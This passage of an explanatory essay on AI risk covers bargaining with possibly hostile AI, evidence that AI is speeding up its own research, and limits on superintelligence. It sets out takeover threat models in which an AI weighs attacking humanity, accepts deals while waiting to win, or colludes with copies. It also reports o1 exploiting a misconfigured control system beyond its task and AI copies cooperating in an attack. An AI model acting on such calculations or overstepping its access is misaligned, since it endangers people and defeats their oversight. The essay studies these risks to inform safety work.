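| Units the agent keeps by trading | Chance of success it needs, if value is proportional to resources | Chance it needs, if value is x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |

The threshold falls if the agent loses less by failing. If people let the risk-averse agent keep half a unit after a failed attempt, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 25%. The threshold also falls if the agent doubts that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that they will break it and leave the agent with nothing, it needs only a 30% chance of success to gamble for the 1,000 units.

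### Paying an AI to cooperate

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that Omohundro's drives are less threatening when an AI has some chance of defeating humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success makes an attack more likely to fail and gives the AI less reason to attempt one. At a 60% chance of success, a risk-averse agent attacks if people offer it 1 unit of resources but cooperates if they offer 10. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

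This proposal uses instrumental convergence as a safety measure. If almost any AI wants resources, people who securely control those resources can offer some to almost any AI in exchange for cooperation, whatever its final goal. It remains unclear how many AIs would accept a modest offer. Shulman claims in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that nearly all goals make an agent risk-averse about resources.

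Salamon, who presented joint work with Shulman, illustrates this with an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make that many, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of getting everything. If it would need the whole universe, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far more than the known universe could hold, the AI may care mostly about the tiny chance that undiscovered physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would then want to run physics experiments, and having a trillion times the resources might not make them a trillion times more likely to succeed. So this AI might also prefer the guaranteed share.

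The example makes risk aversion plausible for many possible goals but, like the theorems based on counting goals, it doesn't show which goals training produces. The exception is also important, because an agent that could use everything within reach, and would value it all equally, is the kind that worried Omohundro and Bostrom.

### Where the bargain breaks down

Salamon points out that trade works only in a middle range of AI power. People don't need to bargain with an AI much weaker than they are, and a much stronger one may be more confident of winning a conflict than of people keeping their side of a deal. This applies even to an agent that wants exactly 1 unit and has no use for the other 999. If it thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a conflict, but only a 95% chance that people will keep providing its unit, it attacks. Easily satisfied agents are therefore safer only while people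 are more likely to keep their promises than the agents are to win a fight. This fits Tarsney's finding that power-seeking is easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach.

People might break their promises deliberately, or be unable to keep them because their governments collapse. Salamon suggests that small promises that people can keep quickly are more credible. But an AI can also accept a deal and break it later. If it has a 10% chance of winning today and expects a 99% chance in five years, it can take the payments and wait. Even then, the deal would give people five years to find better ways of controlling it. Salamon sees the scheme as an extra safety measure and wouldn't want to stake humanity's survival on it.

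AI systems may also be hard to keep easily satisfied. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky argues that a lazy agent might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could be the easiest way to get what it wants. Developers also have little reason to stop at lazy agents. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

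Yudkowsky adds that training on hard problems teaches persistence. OpenAI once asked its model o1 to break into a program and retrieve a hidden flag, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the flag. The model was very persistent, but its task had a clear end, and a system can work very hard toward a limited goal. The argument about developers is stronger, since it requires only that one company build an AI whose goals are hard to satisfy.

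### A little sunlight

Benson-Tilsen and Soares aimed their theorems at people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. Those people can point out that the Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and would lose only that fraction of its energy.

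Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. The $77 is about the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault won't send you the money just because he can afford to, and an AI would likewise need some reason to leave the sunlight. Offering to trade for it may not help either. Arnault wouldn't give you $77 for a cookie if he could buy one for less elsewhere, and Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably produce more with the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange.

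A common reply is that even very slight kindness would be enough. If an AI cared about the Earth a billionth as much as about everything else it could do with the Sun's energy, it would leave the gap, because doing so would give up less than half a billionth of that energy. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about people could save them, but says that the size of the Sun would then hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

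The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would care about people at all. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 projects, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, so any particular project would probably get nothing. But an AI trained on human writing and human approval is more likely to have some concern for people than a random draw would suggest, because the mistaken goals researchers have seen in trained systems tend to resemble the intended ones. That concern might be distorted, though, and an AI with a faint interest in humans might be content to keep a few thousand of them in a reserve.

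Being kind to people may also require the AI to give up more than the sunlight. People left free might build a rival AI. If that created even a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be about 2,200 times the value of the light. A slightly kind AI might therefore keep people alive but take away their ability to threaten it. The AI might also want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth, which can be used to make computers. An AI that dismantled the Sun would have to light the Earth some other way to keep people alive.

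Bargaining could give an indifferent AI a reason to spare the Earth. Before a conflict, it could promise people their sunlight if they didn't resist. The promise would be worth making, and keeping if necessary, to lower the AI's risk of defeat by even one in a billion. But once the AI has won, it gains nothing by keeping its word, and people can foresee this. The promise becomes credible only if something could still punish the AI for breaking it. Bostrom suggests that an AI might suspect it is in a simulation. Such an AI might spare people in case someone is watching, though it could just as easily imagine a watcher who wants something else.

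### Rights to trade

The law is the usual way to make promises credible. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal is for systems of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't be sure of overpowering humanity.

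Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to disempower people first. People can foresee that too, so they have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

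The table gives invented payoffs for such a dilemma, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against switching off AI systems wouldn't solve the problem, because it would mostly take from one side what it gives to the other, and because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. In the table, the law might change the payoffs from peace to 2 for humans and 4 for the AI. The AI would then gain nothing by attacking peaceful humans, but humans would have more reason to attack. For neither side to gain by attacking, each needs at least 4 points from peace, but there are only 6 to share.

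Trade can increase the total payoff. For example, people might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. If a long series of such deals adds 5 points to each side's payoff from peace, each gets 8 if both stay peaceful and only 4 by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace also depends on what each side expects. With these numbers, each side prefers peace if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to stay peaceful.

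Deals between humans and AI systems have to be small enough for a court to enforce, such as an exchange of computing power for research. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But both sides would lose all their future deals in a war. Letting AI systems own property also makes punishment possible, because threatening an AI with a fine achieves little if it owns nothing and already expects its owner to delete it.

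One danger is that an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein consider this and still expect the rights to reduce the risk on balance. By the earlier calculation, whether they are right depends on the AI's values. A risk-averse agent whose holdings grow from 1 unit to 10 through trade needs a 91% chance of success before it will attack, so its new wealth would have to improve its chances enormously. If the agent instead values resources in proportion to their amount, the same gain raises its threshold only from 0.1% to 1%, and the extra wealth could easily make an attack more attractive.

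Trade also requires people to have something worth buying from them. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value for longer than many people think, even if AI surpasses humans at every task, because AI systems may have better uses for their own time. But their argument is weaker if an AI could take over and still get what it had been buying from people, for instance by replacing human labour with robots.

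### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often cite ants to suggest that the strong have no reason to bargain with the weak, since they can take what they want. But ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops, or find leaks inside walls. People can't get these services by force, because killing the ants and taking their food would leave the work undone.

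Grace estimates that a million ants might work for about $5 of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Even a very simple bargain would benefit both sides. If people could explain to the ants in their house that leaving would earn them a plate of honey, people wouldn't have to bother killing them. An AI could explain such an offer to people.

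This is a good answer to the claim that weakness alone rules out trade, but it is less reassuring about the terms. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to work with them, but they own and breed them instead of paying them wages. Grace also recognises that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans, although humans could still offer to stay out of the way.

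A stronger party can also benefit from leaving a weaker one alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young. Zoologists think the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier to catch, and the wolves keep other predators away. But the wolves are not much more powerful than the monkeys, and they can't breed another animal that is better at finding rodents.

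### Many AIs

The discussion so far has assumed a single AI. If there were many AIs, they might restrain one another, because one that seized humanity's resources would become a threat to its rivals. In *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2009) notes that biologists and economists increasingly study how cooperation and competition work together. AI systems that traded with one another would have reasons to protect contracts and property, and people might benefit from the same rules.

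But the AIs could also join forces against people. In one example, ten equally strong AIs have 50 units each, and people have 500. An AI that attacks alone has a 5% chance of taking everything people own, because the other nine oppose it. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it stays peaceful, since a 5% chance of having 550 units is worth 27.5, less than the 50 it already has. If all ten attack together and share the winnings equally, they have a 95% chance of ending up with 100 units each, which is worth 95 to each of them, so they attack. They also have no reason to oppose one another, because with equal shares none of them gets ahead.

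Risk-averse AIs would be less tempted. An agent that values x units at x/(x + 1) would value its present 50 units at 0.98, but a 95% chance of 100 units at only 0.94. Distrust could also prevent an alliance, because each member might expect the others to turn on it after the victory.

Copies of the same system would find it easier to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if millions of copies had identical goals and could coordinate, they would in effect be one decision-maker. In the July attack on Hugging Face, separate copies cooperated even though each had its own task. If a few companies had trained all the AI agents, a world with millions of them could therefore have only a few independent powers.

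Rivalry can also make an AI more willing to attack. If the risk-averse agent with 1 unit thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will take over and leave it with nothing, trading is worth only half as much to it. It will then gamble for the 1,000 units at a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. A war between AIs could harm people even if no AI wanted to. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* warns that catastrophic failures to cooperate could happen between powerful AI systems, and between human groups using powerful but narrow AI tools.

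## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

An AI system or company that pulled far ahead of its rivals would have less reason to bargain with anyone. Such a lead is more likely if AI research speeds itself up. In the model described earlier, AI does all the research, and progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. People still do much of the research, so the current pace of progress is separate evidence.

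### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, efficiency has doubled about 1.6 times for one doubling of effort, so r is about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers in each field as a stand-in for effort. They found that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which puts r above 1. But counting only people can overstate r, because researchers also had more compute for experiments each year, which may account for some of the progress.

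Cunningham and colleagues count both people and compute as effort. For language models, they assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1. A different figure for efficiency would put r well above or below 1. The table shows the r implied by each of five efficiency estimates they collect, assuming effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
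|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The range is wide partly because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from gains in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain, and outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much compute developers have used since 2024. Effort is hard to measure too. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- or threefold a year, but not all staff are researchers. If effort only doubled each year, the middle row would give an r of 1.6 instead of 1. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore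 be growing much faster now, which would lower r unless efficiency gains have also sped up.

The first two rows point to another difficulty. If new algorithms help large models more than small ones, some past gains depended on developers having more compute each year. Software progress could then stall when compute stopped growing, even if r had been above 1 in the past.

### Two answers about compute

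To estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Their main model suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, so a shortage of compute would not cap research. Their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, gives an elasticity of about 0, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more compute.

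The same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 20 times as much of it per researcher. Compute use has grown by a larger factor than its price has fallen, so the elasticity is about 1.3. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 20-fold, and only experiments close to that size are informative. Each useful experiment now costs twice as much relative to wages, but each researcher still runs the same number of them, so the elasticity is 0.

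The answer therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which spending data can't show. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on compute and wages. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still called the findings inconclusive. They suggested giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, with AI systems providing the labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

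### Three kinds of speed

AI companies have reported on AI's role in their own research. Chan and colleagues cite a rise in lightly supervised AI work at Anthropic from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They also cite OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

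These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster each researcher works or how much faster AI improves. Suppose a research project takes ten days: five for coding, two for making decisions and three for waiting while an experiment runs. If AI does the coding almost instantly, it has taken over five of the researcher's seven days of work, or 71%. The researcher now needs two days per project instead of seven, a 3.5-fold gain. But with the three-day wait, the project still takes five days, so if each project builds on the last, research goes only twice as fast. And if software previously supplied 60% of AI progress and growth in compute supplied the rest, overall progress is only 1.6 times as fast.

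In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A year earlier, METR's controlled trial found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The trial is better evidence about the tools it tested, because it measured working time instead of asking for impressions, but those tools are now out of date. Both studies looked at individual workers, and neither measured how quickly AI itself improves.

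The same problem affects Anthropic's productivity figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but in a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was only about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In an earlier Anthropic survey, 27% of the work staff did with its model Claude was tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

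*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how far partial automation can go. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited compute, while people have to do the rest, research capacity can reach at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

times what the people could do alone. The elasticity here measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and it has to be below 1. If it is 0.5, the ceiling is 1.8 when AI can do 26% of the tasks, 25 at 80% and 400 at 95%. Here too, most of the potential gain comes late.

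### The measured pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

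The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its index understated its earlier models' scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

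Causes other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This guess is harder for outsiders to assess than the acceleration itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference in three steps:

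1. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Software progress requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
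3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the gain in labour may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. This is encouragingly close to the tenfold figure, but Cotra considers that figure very uncertain, and the staff are again reporting impressions.

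The second step assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula in the discussion of compute bottlenecks limits the software speedup to 2 times, so no amount of extra labour could raise it to 2.5. If METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, the tightest compute bottlenecks look unlikely. But if progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software needs to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible even at an elasticity of 0.5.

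The staff reports can also be compared with the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the capabilities index. Their estimate of 9% came from spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points. If the gain then rose from fourfold to twelvefold while models improved by another seven points, the increase would be about 17% per point with labour as the only input, enough to pass the threshold. It would be only 8% per point if labour and compute mattered equally.

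### The November forecast

In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its AI timelines, mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that assessment to estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

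The group mainly forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The member who expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The table shows several of the methods they used.

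| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

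These methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent because they rely heavily on evidence from one company. Extrapolation is also sensitive to the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line fitted only to the 1% and 26% figures would reach 90% automation about 13 months after August 2026, while a standard S-shaped curve would take about five months. The remaining tasks could also be the hardest to automate.

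The first method in the table assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, so a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 even if no explosion had begun. Whether an explosion followed would depend on r and on how much compute the new research needed.

### Other readings of the data

AI progress can accelerate without AI research speeding itself up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without making the next advance easier.

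In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offers other explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores. The company had been behind on the index and may have caught up. It may also have trained its Mythos model with an unusually large amount of compute, which would bring future gains forward but be hard to repeat at the same rate. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the progress looks like a single jump only if unreleased models are left out. Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automated work to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

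A sceptic such as Naam could also accept that AI is speeding up research but expect the effect to fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until that part nears its limit or another part limits overall progress. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most where it can test its ideas easily, and some of those gains may soon run out.

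### What to look for in 2027

Over the next year, the most useful comparison will be between AI's share of research work and the pace of progress. If AI takes over most of the work at Anthropic but its models still improve only about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, that would support the sceptics, suggesting that the extra labour was mostly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas or waiting for compute. If the pace rose to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in compute, that would be strong evidence for a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better software as extra compute, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

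If other companies also speed up as their own research becomes more automated, catching up or a quirk of Anthropic's index would be a poor explanation for Anthropic's speedup. Those explanations would look better if Anthropic's progress returned to its old trend once it stopped increasing training compute so quickly.

A slowdown in the supply of compute would be especially informative. If software kept improving at the same pace while AI did more of the research, Whitfill and Wu's estimate that labour cannot replace compute would look wrong. If software progress slowed along with compute despite the extra labour, an intelligence explosion from software alone would look much less likely.

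## How much greater intelligence can achieve

Even if AI research speeds itself up, machines will get far ahead of people only at tasks that can be done much better than people do them now. Noughts and crosses isn't one of these, because any careful adult already plays it perfectly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a task can also allow little improvement because it is too hard for anyone, however intelligent. People disagree about how many important tasks are that hard, and about whether a machine would need to be good at them to leave people behind.

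### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding minds or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

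Bostrom begins his argument that AI could think much faster than people by comparing neurons with computer hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, but chips can exchange signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. These differences allow for a very large speedup, though an AI wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because billions of neurons work at once and a chip may need many cycles to do the work of one neuron.

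At a million times human speed, a machine would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. Everything outside it would be very slow by comparison. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, and the machine could do 37 hours' worth of human thinking while it waited. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions that such a mind could partly avoid these delays by being very small or by working in a virtual world.

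In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 100 years of continuous work for one agent. Naam's doubts about adding more agents apply better to problems that are harder to divide among them.

### Chimpanzees and people

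A difference in the quality of intelligence is harder to imagine, so people often compare humans with chimpanzees. In *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates the book of the same title, Bostrom (2009) argues that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. A chimpanzee that thought a million times as fast would presumably still not discover quantum mechanics. If a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, people might be unable even to understand its plans.

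The physicist David Deutsch rejects this comparison. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he argues that a brain is a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. Speed and memory are therefore the only hardware limits on human thought, he says, and people could extend both with the technology that makes machines fast. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that aliens might grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains suit those ideas. Deutsch replies that any such special hardware would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of a human brain, and the person could grasp the idea too.

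On this view, chimpanzees mainly lack the right program. Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect. People already have the program, so they can understand anything that anyone can explain.

Patel objects that more than a fifth of American adults can't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could learn what they would need, but that this might mean absorbing a whole culture, which few people are motivated enough to do. A deeper problem is that a universal computer runs programs that somebody gives it, whereas a person has to come up with an explanation, which takes more than the ability to follow steps. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a kindergartner could learn the rules for manipulating logical symbols, and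 so carry out any computation, without understanding why.

Suppose Deutsch is right, and machines differ from us only in speed and memory. A machine a million times as fast as a person could develop a theory in one day that would take the person 2,700 years. The person might still learn the theory in a year, since learning is usually much quicker than discovering. This would make machines easier to supervise, because no discovery would be permanently beyond human understanding. But it wouldn't help people in a conflict that ended before they had learned the theory. People would also have to upgrade themselves to keep up, and speeding up a brain is much harder than moving an AI to faster chips.

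Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison for a different reason. They think it makes little sense to rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is how much power each has to change its surroundings. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think we should compare it with people using AI.

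That comparison is much more favourable to people, but it assumes that the AI they use acts in their interest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person playing chess with a computer's help can hardly do better than play whatever move the computer suggests. If the same became true of military or business strategy, people would keep their power only as long as the AI's advice served their goals.

### Predicting a chaotic world

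Some limits come from the world and would apply to any mind. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. No instrument measures the air perfectly, and the small errors in measurement grow until they limit how far ahead any mind could forecast.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial measurements were a thousand times more precise, the error would need about ten more doublings to reach the same size, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. That would extend the forecast by about 20 days. Extending it by another 20 days would require measurements a million times as precise as the original ones.

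Real weather is harder to predict than this. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) found that cutting today's initial uncertainty tenfold would extend forecasts by up to 5 days, from about 10 days now. In the example above, the same cut would add 6.6 days. Very small errors also tend to grow faster than larger ones, so each improvement may gain less time than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added 5 days, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on, no amount of precision would add more than 10 days. Such a limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and meteorologists have long put it at roughly two weeks.

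Other systems become unpredictable much sooner. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the disks.

But people can be wrong about where such limits lie. By one estimate, a program would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records to learn to forecast the weather from past data alone. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models do well because their training data leave out fast, small-scale changes. The models learn the average effect of these changes on large-scale weather without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. One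 such model, Pangu-Weather, has versions that move the forecast forward in steps of different lengths. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2 days with one-hour steps, even though the one-hour version behaved more like the real atmosphere.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions for another AI model, GraphCast, to make its forecasts match the weather that had followed. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days. However, they could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the later weather, and it is still unclear whether anyone could find such conditions in advance. The same conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's errors by at most 21%, and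 *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) concludes that part of the adjustment makes up for GraphCast's own mistakes.

Even a firm limit on prediction might not protect people from a superintelligence. People can outsmart chimpanzees without being able to forecast next month's weather. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that the limits are real but wouldn't stop a machine from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would have to predict only one bounce at a time.

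### Experiments that take their own time

Thinking faster doesn't make a patient respond to a drug any sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will often need to experiment on people or organisations to learn anything new about medicine or economic policy. They think the social costs of these experiments put a hard limit on how fast such knowledge can grow.

Greater intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one in ten promising drugs works and testing each one takes five years. A company that tests them one at a time will need 50 years, on average, to find one that works. A machine that chose candidates well enough for half of them to work would cut the average to 10 years, saving 40. A machine that always chose correctly would save only five more, because its first choice would still take five years to test. After that, more intelligence would help only if it found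 a quicker test that people trusted.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where machines benefit enormously from their speed. They argue that in many other tasks, skilled people already do almost as well as anyone could, and the remaining "irreducible error" is due to chance. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

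How much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can find out. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that 70% of the incumbents in a set of elections will win. Someone who can't tell the elections apart does best by always saying 70%, for an average score of 0.21. Always saying 60% scores 0.22. A better-informed forecaster who can see that half of the incumbents have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance scores 0.17, so some of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information.

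The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. The table shows results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
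| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. This objection applies less to the Metaculus results because the professionals compete each season. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought AI couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks it is close.

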